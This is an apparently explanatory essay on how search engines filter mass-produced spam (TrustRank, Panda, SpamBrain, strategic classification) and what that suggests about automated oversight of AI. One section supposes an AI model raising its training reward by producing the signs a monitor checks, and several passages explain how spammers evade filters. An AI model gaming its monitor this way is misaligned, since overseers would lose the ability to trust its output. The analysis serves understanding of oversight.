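# How search engines fight mass-produced content, and what this shows about automated oversight of AI

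## What a search filter does and how it resembles oversight of AI output

Web spam is content that people publish to rank well in search engines rather than to help readers. Search engines fight it with filters, which are automated systems that remove a page from the results, lower its ranking or leave it alone. This contest is nearly as old as web search, but spam has become much cheaper to produce. Spammers once had to copy text, pay writers or publish gibberish. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write thousands of fluent pages for almost nothing.

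Companies that develop AI systems have a similar problem. Their models produce more code, answers and reports than any staff could read, so software has to do most of the checking, which is usually called automated oversight. Search engines have done something similar for more than two decades, against authors who earn money whenever they get a page past the filter. Most of the evidence concerns Google, because it holds most of the search market and has published most of the documentation. Much of that evidence is Google's account of its own work.

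### From publication to a search result

In its guide to how Search works, Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. There is no central list of all web pages, so a program called Googlebot (the crawler) finds new ones by following links from pages it already knows. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. An algorithm decides which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it takes from each, so Googlebot does not fetch every page it discovers.

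The next step is indexing, in which software analyses a page's text, images and title and groups the page with others that have similar content. Google picks the most representative page in each group, the "canonical" page, as the one it may show in results. A plain copy of somebody else's article is therefore unlikely to appear separately. Google may then add the canonical page and its details to the index, the large database from which all results come. It does not guarantee that a page will be indexed, and it lists low-quality content among the common reasons why a page is left out.

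Serving happens when a user types a query. Ranking systems search the index for matching pages and order them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. Low quality can count against a page here too, so a page may stay in the index for years and hardly ever appear in results.

### Where a filter can act

Filters work at more than one of these points. Google (2021), reporting on spam in 2020, described a first check during crawling that keeps some content out of the index. The check need not depend on a page's text. In one case that year, spammers broke into vulnerable sites, posed as the owners in Search Console (Google's free service for people who run websites) and asked Google to index the pages they had planted. Google used AI to identify the suspicious ownership claims and blocked the pages that way.

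A second check runs when somebody searches. If a matching page looks like spam, the system keeps it out of the top results, and Google uses the finding to improve the earlier check. A demotion lowers a page or site in the results but leaves it in the index. Removal takes it out of the results entirely, although the page stays up on its own site, which Google doesn't control.

Google's spam-detection systems run all the time. The best known is SpamBrain, which uses machine learning. Google calls a notable improvement to its spam detection a spam update, and it releases these from time to time. In *Google Answers Why Spam Updates Need To Happen*, Montti quotes John Mueller of Google, who explains that most systems update automatically and that Google tries to announce the bigger changes so that site owners can make sense of a jump in their figures. Search Engine Land's *The new reality of Google's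 spam enforcement* describes a core update, by contrast, as a broad adjustment of rankings across the whole index, which can push a site down even though its owner broke no rule.

A manual action is the only penalty that starts with a person. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, a help page for site owners, Google issues one when a human reviewer decides that pages on a site break the spam policies. Some or all of the site then ranks lower in the results or disappears from them. Google notifies the owner, who has to fix every affected page before asking for reconsideration, which usually takes days or weeks. Fixing only some of the pages does not restore part of the site. An automated demotion comes without notice, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. The owner has to work out what happened from falling traffic, change the site and wait, possibly for months,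 until Google's systems detect that it complies. With either penalty, the site can also lose Google's advertisements, because Google's rules for publishers bar them from pages that violate the spam policies.

Human reviewers handle very little of the spam Google finds. Google issued 2.9 million manual actions in 2020, or about 7,900 a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021). Google said it discovered 40 billion spammy pages a day that year, and its undated page *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* still gives that figure. One manual action can cover a whole site, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Google doesn't try to close it with more reviewers. Google (2020) said it would use spam reports from the public only to improve its detection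 algorithms, because fixing a weakness in automated detection usually does more good than punishing one site.

### What Google forbids

Google's spam policies prohibit scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping ...". The content is typically unoriginal and gives readers little or nothing, "no matter how it's created". A thousand worthless pages break the rule whether a language model wrote them, a template filled them in from a spreadsheet or freelancers typed them, but a useful page written by a language model does not. Google introduced the rule in March 2024, replacing an older one against automatically generated content.

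Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value for users, running scraped text through a translator or synonym tool, and combining passages from other people's pages. Another is creating several sites to hide how much content one operator produces. A filter that checks one page at a time, or even one site at a time, cannot catch that.

The definition depends on a page's purpose and value, neither of which is stated on the page. Two sites could each use a template to make fifty thousand pages, one for every town in a country. One site gives each town's bus times, while the other repeats the same paragraph about plumbers with the town's name changed. Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the policy, and that nothing in its documentation makes volume a violation by itself. A page limit would be easy to enforce,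 but any limit that removed the plumber site would also remove the bus site.

So the filter has to infer purpose from other evidence. One shortcut is to use the quality of the rest of the site. Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of its domain. The filter then doesn't have to assess fifty thousand pages one by one, but a good page on a bad site starts at a disadvantage.

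### The same roles in the supervision of AI

Take away the details of web search and what remains is a generator, a reward, a filter and a few people.

The generator is whatever makes the content, such as a writer, a template, a language model or a network of accounts. Its owner's reward is traffic, which turns into advertising income or sales. Google wants to know whether a page helps anybody, but the filter can't measure that directly. It relies on signals that tend to go with helpful pages. Unhelpful pages can show the same signals, so Google keeps the details private. After its founders published a paper in 1999 on PageRank, which rates a page by the links that point to it, spammers began paying each other for links.

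When a company supervises AI output, the model is the generator. In training, its reward is a score that may come from an automated test, another model or people who rate its answers. The filter is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or a second model that reads the output and flags what looks wrong. Like a search filter, it relies on signs of quality, such as whether code passes its tests or an explanation is coherent. Unsound code can pass its tests, much as a worthless page can have the right links. If the reward depends on these signs, the generator can improve its score by producing them.

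Google uses human judgement in two ways. Its reviewers look at suspect sites and penalise them, much as staff at an AI company investigate output that a monitor has flagged. Google also uses thousands of outside quality raters, who grade search results by written guidelines. It uses their grades to check whether its systems are working, not to set the rank of any page. An AI company likewise needs people to check its monitors by grading a sample of output, including output that no monitor flagged. In both settings, the sample is a tiny fraction of the total.

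Microsoft's search engine, Bing, already uses filters of this kind with its AI features. According to Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026, classifiers screen both search queries and prompts to those features. When they flag a prompt, Bing may withhold the generated answer, steer the user to another topic or fall back on ordinary web search. These filters check the user's request rather than the model's output, and they look for topics such as self-harm and violence rather than spam. Still, Microsoft tracks them with measures that also suit a spam filter, including precision, recall, "under blocking" and "over blocking".

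The most obvious difference is that a developer can retrain its own model, while Google has no such control over the people who write for the web. But both have too much material for people to review it all.

### Precision, recall and the cost of volume

Recall is the share of all violations that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. A false positive is a legitimate page or site that the filter treats as spam, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate pages treated this way. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. But precision is a share of the flagged pages, while the false-positive rate is a share of all legitimate pages, so the two can give very different pictures of how often a filter is wrong.

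Suppose a search engine finds 1,000,000 new pages a day, of which 100,000 are spam and 900,000 are legitimate. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it catches 95,000 spam pages, misses 5,000, and wrongly removes 9,000 legitimate pages. Precision is therefore 95,000 out of 104,000, or about 91%. About 9% of removals are mistakes, even though the filter removes only 1% of legitimate pages.

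If spam grows tenfold, to 1,000,000 pages a day, while honest authors publish as before, the same filter lets 50,000 spam pages through. Spam's share of the pages that pass the filter rises from about 0.6% to more than 5%, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

To get back to 5,000 missed pages a day, the engine needs a recall of 99.5%. In general, if S spam pages arrive each day and at most M can be allowed through, the engine needs a recall of 1 − M/S. If M stays fixed, every tenfold increase in spam cuts the tolerable miss rate to a tenth.

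The quickest way to raise recall is to make the filter stricter. Such a filter typically scores each page on how much it resembles spam and acts on every page above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam, but also more honest pages that look like it. If the setting that achieves 99.5% recall wrongly removes 5% of honest pages, the filter removes 45,000 honest pages a day, five times as many as before.

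| Situation | Spam pages a day | Recall | False-positive rate | Spam let through | Honest pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| Ten times the spam, same filter | 1,000,000 | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| Ten times the spam, stricter filter | 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 5% | 5,000 | 45,000 | 96% |

The 5% is an assumption. The actual tradeoff between catching spam and wrongly filtering honest work depends on how well the signals separate the two. A filter with better signals could catch more spam without filtering out more honest work. Fluent generated text worsens the tradeoff because it makes spam look more like everything else.

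In the middle row, precision climbs from 91% to 99% while the results get worse, because there is much more spam for the filter to catch. High precision is therefore weak evidence that a filter is keeping up.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 38,983,482 actions against whole domains for spam in Search from January to June of that year. Automated detection accounts for all but 89,564 of them, or 99.8%. Google puts the typical precision of its webspam detectors at approximately 99% and gives no figure for recall. If that precision held across the automated actions, about 389,000 of them would have been mistakes. This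 estimate is rough because Google does not tie the 99% to that count or explain how it calculated the percentage.

Google's other well-known figure doesn't show how much spam the filter misses. Google (2023) reported that more than 99% of visits from Search in 2022 were free of spam, the same level it had estimated for 2020. The figure counts visits, so a spam page that nobody clicks doesn't affect it. A filter with poor recall could therefore score well as long as the spam it missed ranked too low to get many clicks. Google also reported that SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, but either better detection or more spam could explain that increase.

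Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the spam that got through. The usual remedy is to have people judge a random sample of everything, including what the filter passed. Google does this for some of its other services. On Google Maps it had people check a random sample of all user contributions and found that 88% of the automated decisions were correct. On YouTube it samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and estimates the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules. For the second quarter of 2025, the estimate was 0.14% to 0.15%, excluding spam.

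Such sampling takes a lot of work when violations are rare. In the invented example, before the growth in spam, a random sample of 1,000 pages that passed the filter would contain five or six spam pages on average, but could easily contain three or nine by chance. To tell a recall of 95% from one of 97%, people able to recognise the spam that the filter missed would have to read several thousand pages carefully.

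## 2000 to 2022: spam filters before generated text was fluent and cheap

### Keywords, links and doorways

Search engines of the 1990s ranked a page largely by the words on it. A common measure was TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a query word appears on a page by a factor that is higher for words that few other pages contain. Site owners can't change how rare a word is across the web, but they can raise a page's score by repeating the word on it. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes two forms of this spamming, known as keyword stuffing. A spammer can repeat a few terms to rank well for a few queries, or add hundreds of unrelated terms to a page so that it matches many queries.

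Pages stuffed with keywords look absurd to readers, so spammers often hid the extra words from them. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's web spam team, gave WNYC Studios the example of a pornographic page with the word "cartoons" in white text on a white background. Cloaking goes further by sending a search engine's crawler a different page from the one people see. The spammer's server identifies the crawler, for instance by its network address.

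Once search engines counted links as well as words, spammers built link farms, groups of pages that exist only to link to a page the spammer wants to promote. They also tricked honest sites into linking to them. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes spammers who posted links on unmoderated message boards. Others set up a "honey pot", a collection of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. People linked to the documentation, which raised the rank of the spam.

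Doorway pages are large sets of nearly identical pages that each target a slightly different query and all send visitors to the same place. Gyöngyi and his co-authors describe a similar trick, in which thousands of web addresses, each containing a different camera model and the words "lens case", all lead to a single machine. Many search engines at the time gave extra weight to words in a site's address.

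Most people would recognise these tricks within seconds. Search companies therefore employed specialists to look for spam, and the engine stopped crawling any spam page they found. This was slow and expensive, so much of the research in the following years tried to use a small number of expert judgements to detect spam across a very large web.

### TrustRank: spreading trust from hand-picked sites

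TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Spam pages often link to good pages, but that doesn't matter if the search engine follows links only outwards from pages it already trusts.

The method is a small change to PageRank. In PageRank, the score r(p) of a page p is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · 1/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a small fixed amount of score, (1 − α)/N, which makes link farms worthwhile. A spammer who creates a thousand bogus pages gets a thousand times this amount and can pass most of it to one target.

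TrustRank gives the allowance only to pages that a person has approved:

t(p) = α · Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · d(p)

If the person approves k pages, d(p) is 1/k for each of them and zero for every other page. A thousand bogus pages then have no trust to pass on unless they get a link from a page that has some.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The program reverses every link and computes PageRank on the reversed web. High scores now go to pages from which a reader can reach many others, which makes them good places to start.
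2. A person inspects the highest-scoring pages and approves the good ones, which become the seeds.
3. The program divides the starting trust equally among the seeds.
4. It applies the formula repeatedly (20 times in the experiment), so that trust spreads along the links, with each page splitting its trust among the pages it links to and α reducing it at every step.

Gyöngyi and his co-authors work through an example web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good and 5 to 7 are spam. A person inspects pages 2, 4 and 5 and approves 2 and 4. Page 2 ends with a score of 0.18 and links to pages 3 and 4. Page 4 receives half of page 2's score, multiplied by α (0.85), plus its own allowance as a seed, which gives 0.85 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.15.

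The method makes two mistakes in this example. Page 1 is good but gets a score of zero because no page links to it. Page 5 is spam but gets 0.13, slightly more than the good page 3, because of a mistaken link from page 4. The person had already inspected and rejected page 5, but the formula uses only approvals.

The researchers tested the method on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a well-known search engine, grouping its several billion pages into 31 million sites. Many of the sites with the highest reversed scores were spam, because spammers had copied the whole of the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and so linked to everything it listed. The researchers therefore kept only those of the top 25,000 sites that appeared in a major web directory, which left about 7,900. They inspected 1,250 of these and approved 178. An approved site had to be free of spam and have an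 identifiable owner, such as a university or government body, because sites with such owners seemed less likely to deteriorate later.

To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and his colleagues sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites at random from each group. Gyöngyi judged these himself, after watching search companies' experts at work. Of the 748 sites he could classify, 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam. TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none, and TrustRank moved the spam sites from PageRank's second group down seven groups on average.

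TrustRank worked well for choosing sites for the top of the results but poorly for deciding which sites to remove, because a low score was much less informative than a high one. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero, whether they were good or bad. If an engine kept only the top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites it kept would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, but it would keep only 55% of the good sites. Those percentages imply that, to remove about 80 spam sites from the sample, the engine would also remove about 275 good ones.

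The idea behind TrustRank seems to have lasted at Google. In 2025, during the US government's antitrust case over search, the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source and said it feeds into Google's quality score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The notes of the call don't mention TrustRank, but this distance is close to what TrustRank measures.

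### Content analysis: the statistics of a spam page

A filter can also examine the page itself, which works even if nobody links to it. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) argued that spam, especially machine-generated spam, differs statistically from the rest of the web. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues built a filter on that idea in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006).

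Researchers took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million pages that MSN Search, then Microsoft's search engine, had crawled in August 2004. They labelled every page in the sample by hand and found that 2,364, or 13.8%, were spam. The true share on the web was probably higher, because MSN's crawler favoured important pages and already screened out some spam.

Then they measured features that might give spam away. None of these requires a program to understand the text.

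| Feature | Trick it picks up | Share of spam in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the title | Keywords stuffed into the title | More than half of pages with 24 or more title words |
| Average word length | Run-together search terms such as "freemp3" | Half of pages with an average of 8 letters, all of those with an average of 10 |
| Compression ratio | The same text repeated many times | 70% of pages that shrink to a quarter of their size or less |

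Compression works as a test because programs such as GZIP save space by replacing repeated text with a reference to its first appearance. Pages with more repetition therefore shrink more.

Another feature measured how ordinary the sequences of words on a page were. The program split each page into overlapping runs of, for example, three words and looked up how common each run was in the whole collection. For a page with k runs, the score is

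−(1/k) · Σ log P(run)

where P(run) is that run's share of all the runs in the collection. A high score means that the page consists of rare sequences. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale. Random words from a dictionary form sequences that hardly anybody writes, so they score high, while the low-scoring spam probably repeated itself.

The best single feature, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam on its own. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree, a program that sorts pages by running a series of tests on their features. It might first test whether a page's word sequences are rarer than a certain cut-off and then, depending on the result, how many of the 1,000 most common English words the page contains. Training picks the tests and cut-offs that best separate the spam in the labelled sample from the other pages.

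A single tree caught 82.1% of the spam, and 84.2% of the pages it flagged were spam. The researchers improved on this with boosting, in which the program builds a series of trees, each giving more weight to the pages that earlier trees misclassified, and combines their results. With ten trees, the filter caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones (1.3%), so 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam.

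These are good results for such crude measurements, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers tested the filter only on pages not used to train it, but both sets of pages came from the same sample, collected before spammers could react to the filter. Ntoulas and his co-authors expected the results to worsen somewhat once spammers did react. They pointed out that adding common words to a meaningless page would fool one of their measures, and they planned to look for ways to recognise artificially generated text.

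They also set a modest goal, writing that "Victory does not require perfection." The filter only had to catch enough spam to change the economics for spammers, ideally until effective spam cost more to make than genuine content. By that standard, a recall of 86% might be plenty if each page costs the spammer real money, but far too low if pages are nearly free.

### Content farms and Panda

Content farms were companies that produced readable pages cheaply. They published huge numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for and made money from the advertisements beside them. Demand Media produced thousands of articles a day based on popular search terms, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes 'low-quality' websites in search overhaul* (2011). Kim recalled farms that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands on each topic.

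A filter trained to spot repetition and random words would have found little to flag, because people had written the articles in ordinary sentences. Links didn't help either, because the farms' large sites exploited a Google signal that rated a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Another Google engineer, Pandu Nayak, explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) that Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. Kim had started Google's page quality team around 2008, when the problem appeared.

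Google released Panda, its main answer to mass-produced content, in the United States in February 2011. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide that April. In August it added most other languages, where Panda typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011). These percentages don't measure how often Panda was right.

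Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed 23 questions to explain what Google was looking for. The questions include whether you would trust the site with your credit card details, whether the article would belong in a printed magazine, and whether the site picks its topics by guessing what will rank well. People can answer such questions, but software needs measurable signals instead, and Google did not disclose the signals it used.

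Google's patents from the period suggest how it could get from the questions to a filter. One filed in 2008 describes a system in which people rate a sample of websites and a model learns how their ratings relate to signals that software can measure. The model then predicts ratings for sites that nobody has looked at. *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?*, an article about the patent, notes how closely this resembles Google's public account of Panda. A related patent by Cortes and Riley (2015), *Prediction of human ratings or rankings of information retrieval quality*, applies the same approach to individual documents. A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method, but Kim described a similar approach. For most ranking signals, Kim said, Google takes data such as page content, clicks and labels from human raters, and runs a regression to find the formula that best fits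 the data.

Quality raters may therefore have a lot of influence even if, as Google was already saying in its 2012 guidelines (quoted in beSpacific's *Google Search Quality Rating Guidelines, November 2012*), their grades do not set rankings directly. If Google fits a signal to thousands of their labels, the raters' shared preferences, including any shared mistakes, can affect sites that no rater has seen.

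Google had one check on Panda that did not come from its raters. A week before the launch, it had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use this data, yet it demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most often. That is good evidence that Panda found the worst offenders, but not evidence about the sites it demoted by mistake, which were unlikely to be among the most blocked. In April 2011, Google (2011) began to use data about blocked sites in its ranking in some cases, which made it less useful as an independent check.

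### One score for a whole site

Google warned that, under Panda, poor content on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site, and it advised owners to improve weak pages, merge them, delete them or move them to another domain. Kim's notes similarly describe Google's present quality score as largely static and mostly a property of the site, whatever the query. Another Google patent, *Site quality score*, describes a score for an entire site based on signs that people seek it out and prefer it.

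Judging whole sites is attractive partly because it averages out a filter's errors on single pages. Suppose a filter flags 80% of bad pages but also 10% of good ones. If the search engine removes every flagged page, it loses a tenth of all good pages. If it instead counts flags across sites of 200 pages each, a site with only bad pages will have about 160 flags, and a site with only good pages about 20. The engine can then demote every site with more than 90 flags and almost never confuse the two.

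This works only if the filter's mistakes on different pages are independent, and often they won't be. If something about an honest site's layout or writing style triggers the filter, it may flag most of the pages, and adding up the flags then makes the mistake worse. If 120 of a mixed site's 200 pages are bad, the site will have about 104 flags, and the engine will demote the 80 good pages along with the rest. A site-wide score also gives a spammer a reason to spread content over many domains, so that one demotion affects less of it.

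### Penguin: the same move against links

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, which targeted sites that bought or traded links to rank higher, much as Panda had targeted thin content. Penguin also targeted keyword stuffing, and Google said that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English. A site that cleaned up its links could not recover until Google ran Penguin again, which once took almost two years, from late 2014 to September 2016. Penalizing sites for bad links also meant that someone could, in principle, hurt a competitor by pointing spam links at its site. In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool for disowning unwanted links. The 2016 version of Penguin ran continuously and mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site, which made this kind of sabotage much less effective.

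### SpamBrain and its reported results

Google began using SpamBrain in 2018 but first named it publicly in April 2022, in its report on spam in 2021. Google says it can adapt the system to different kinds of abuse, but it has not published the design or any test like the one Ntoulas and his colleagues ran, which counted mistakes on a labelled sample.

A learned system is also harder to fix. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted almost all of Google's ranking signals, mainly so that they would know what to fix when something broke. Engineers can inspect and change a hand-set threshold, but they have much more trouble finding out why a large learned model flagged a particular site.

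In its yearly reports, Google said that SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. The 2022 total was 200 times what the system found when it was new. These figures imply roughly a thirtyfold rise between 2020 and 2022 and a sevenfold rise before that. But Google did not publish the number of sites or estimate how many SpamBrain missed, and a small count in the first year can easily lead to a large multiple later.

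Some other figures are closer to what a user would notice. In its report on 2020, Google said it had reduced sites with automatically generated and copied content by more than 80% compared with a couple of years earlier. For 2021 it reported a 75% drop in gibberish spam on hosting platforms, where anybody can put up a page. In December 2022 Google also began using SpamBrain to detect sites that bought links and sites that existed mainly to pass them on. It said this update found 50 times as many link spam sites as the previous one.

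Taken at face value, these figures suggest that by 2021 Google was getting better at removing the older kind of automatically generated text, which was often easy to recognise as nonsense.

### When machine-written meant badly written

Language models began to change generated text in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. Its output was often fluent for a few sentences and then became incoherent. Researchers built detectors to tell it from human writing. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google Research, showed that a detector of machine-written text could also pick out badly written web pages, even though nobody had trained it to judge quality.

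They tested two detectors. The first was a 356-million-parameter language model that OpenAI had trained on examples of GPT-2's output. It reads up to the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a page and estimates the probability that a machine wrote it. The second, GLTR, is closer to the word-sequence measure of 2006. For each word on the page, GPT-2 ranks all the words that could have appeared there by likelihood, and GLTR counts how often the actual word was in the top 10, 100 or 1,000. GPT-2 picks likely words more consistently than people do, so a simple classifier can use those counts to tell its text from human writing.

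Neither detector was especially accurate at its original task. On a balanced mix of human writing and GPT-2 output, OpenAI's detector was correct 85% of the time and GLTR 75%.

To test whether the scores were related to quality, the researchers took long pages from a random sample of 500 million English web documents. For each detector they picked 105 of these pages: 35 with some of the highest machine-written scores, 35 from the middle and 35 with some of the lowest. Two people graded every page as incomprehensible, understandable but poorly written, or reasonably well written. Their grades agreed well with the scores from OpenAI's detector, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation for GLTR was 0.71. For an ordinary spam classifier, which the team had trained on labelled examples, the correlations were only 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets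 of pages.

The experiment makes the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice. The team took its pages from three narrow bands, each half a percent wide, at the top, middle and bottom of the scores. Extremes are easier to agree about than the many pages in between, so the correlation across all pages would probably be lower. The comparison also favored the detectors, because the rival classifier was trained on spam emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, not on spam web pages. The graders judged only the language, so a well-written page full of false claims would have received top marks.

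Still, the detectors needed no examples of bad pages, which are hard to collect because they vary so much. Bahri and his colleagues ran OpenAI's detector over all 500 million documents and examined the highest-scoring 0.01%. They found text that seemed to have been machine-translated into another language and back, sites selling student essays, strings of keywords, and pornographic pages with long passages of hidden nonsense. In one low-quality example from the study, advertisements for weight-loss pills interrupt a story about an emperor's guards. The share of low-quality pages jumped in early 2019. The researchers suggested that better text generators might be one reason, but they did not show that a language model had written any of the pages.

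The detector flagged these pages because they tended to be incoherent, like GPT-2's output, though GPT-2 had not written most of them. The finding therefore depended on machines writing badly. A better language model would produce coherent text, so even if the detector still gave that text a high machine-written score, the score would no longer be a sign of poor writing.

The other filters of the period relied on a similar assumption, that bad pages either look bad or have the wrong sites linking to them. This was usually true because somebody who wanted ten thousand pages could not afford to have an expert write each one, and the cheaper methods left traces. Copying left duplicates, templates left repetition, and random words left odd sequences. A student earning 50 cents wrote proper sentences but had no time to check facts, which is why the questions behind Panda were about expertise and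 care. All of these filters looked for signs that a page had been made cheaply, and none tested whether it was true or useful.

### The helpful content system

In August 2022 Google applied the idea of a site-wide score more openly than before. Its new helpful content system used a machine-learning model to identify content that seemed to have little value or seemed unhelpful to searchers. Google also gave site owners a list of questions much like the one from 2011. It asked whether they were using extensive automation to produce content on many topics, whether they mainly summarised what others had said, and whether readers would leave feeling they had to search again.

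The result was a site-wide signal. If a site had a relatively high amount of unhelpful content, all of its pages became less likely to rank well, including the helpful ones. The effect was stronger for sites with more unhelpful content. The signal was one of many, so a good page on such a site could still rank if other signals showed it was useful for a particular query. Google classed this as a ranking signal, not a spam penalty.

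The system started with English-language searches and covered all languages from December 2022. The model ran continuously, but recovery was slow by design. The signal might still apply for months after an owner deleted the unhelpful pages, until the system detected that such content had not returned in the long term. This delay made a quick clean-up pointless for spammers, but it applied equally to honest sites that the model had misclassified. That problem became much more visible after Google updated the system in September 2023.

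## 2004 onwards: the theory of authors who adapt to the ranking

Keyword stuffing, link farms and content farms were all responses to how search engines ranked pages at the time. This year's spam will therefore differ from the spam a filter learned from last year, partly because spammers have reacted to the filter. Since 2004, researchers have studied this reaction as a game between authors and the filter's designer. Their models leave out most of what a real search engine does, but they explain why a filter that used to work can fail when the cost of writing falls.

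### Spammers who weigh costs against gains

Machine learning normally assumes that the items a filter will judge come from the same source as the examples it learned from. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) dropped that assumption for email spam. In its model, a spammer can alter a message before sending it. Getting past the filter has a value, and each change has a cost, such as making the advertisement less effective. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them only if their cost is less than the value of getting through.

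The researchers attacked a common type of spam filter that adds up the evidence from each word in a message. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At first the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. After a simulated spammer added up to 20 innocent-looking words to each spam message, it missed all 481.

They also built a filter designed to account for this. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised to look exactly like that message, and counts their probability towards the chance that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

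The new filter had a large advantage because it was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer still assumed that the old filter was in place. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other, the spammer by adding words and the filter by retraining. The spammer's favourite innocent words became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again. As a result, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

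### Choosing a threshold that authors will try to reach

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the problem in a more general form. The filter's designer commits to a rule and publishes it. Each author then decides whether to change the page. The designer wants the verdict to match what the page deserved before the change. An author whose page starts as x chooses the version y that maximises

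f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value to the author of the filter's verdict on y, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. An author whose page already passes leaves it alone, and so does one for whom passing would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose a search engine scores pages from 0 to 10, and a page's score equals its true quality unless its author manipulates it. The engine wants to rank only pages of quality 6 or more. Being ranked is worth $1 to an author, and each extra point of score costs $0.50 without improving the page. Authors will therefore add up to 2 points if we assume they go ahead even when they would only break even. With a threshold of 6, pages of quality 4 get in. With a threshold of 8, only pages of quality 6 or more can get in, and all of them can, even though many of the scores are inflated.

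If each point costs only 0.1, authors can raise a page's score by 10 points. The threshold would then have to be 16, but the scale stops at 10. Even a page of quality 0 can reach the top score, so no threshold on this signal separates good pages from bad.

| Cost of one point | Points an author can climb | Threshold needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | The filter admits exactly the pages of quality 6 or more |
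| 0.25 | 4 | 10 | The same, but the threshold can go no higher |
| 0.2 | 5 | 11 | A threshold of 10 admits pages of quality 5 or more |
| 0.1 | 10 | 16 | A threshold of 10 admits every page |

The engine can make up for manipulation by raising the threshold as long as the cost is at least 0.25. Below that, bad pages start to get through, and at 0.1 all of them do. More training examples wouldn't help at 0.1, because every page ends up with the same score when the threshold is 10.

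*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a published threshold of 52 perfectly enforces a true standard of 50. Real filters use many signals, which makes the best rule much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for one natural class of costs, but proved that for costs in general even a close approximation is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

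### Signals that are expensive to fake

Hardt and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools selected pupils on that basis, parents would buy books that nobody reads. Links also stopped being a good measure once spammers began trading them. The threshold example suggests a limit to the law, though, because when a point costs 0.5, the score is still useful even though authors aim for it.

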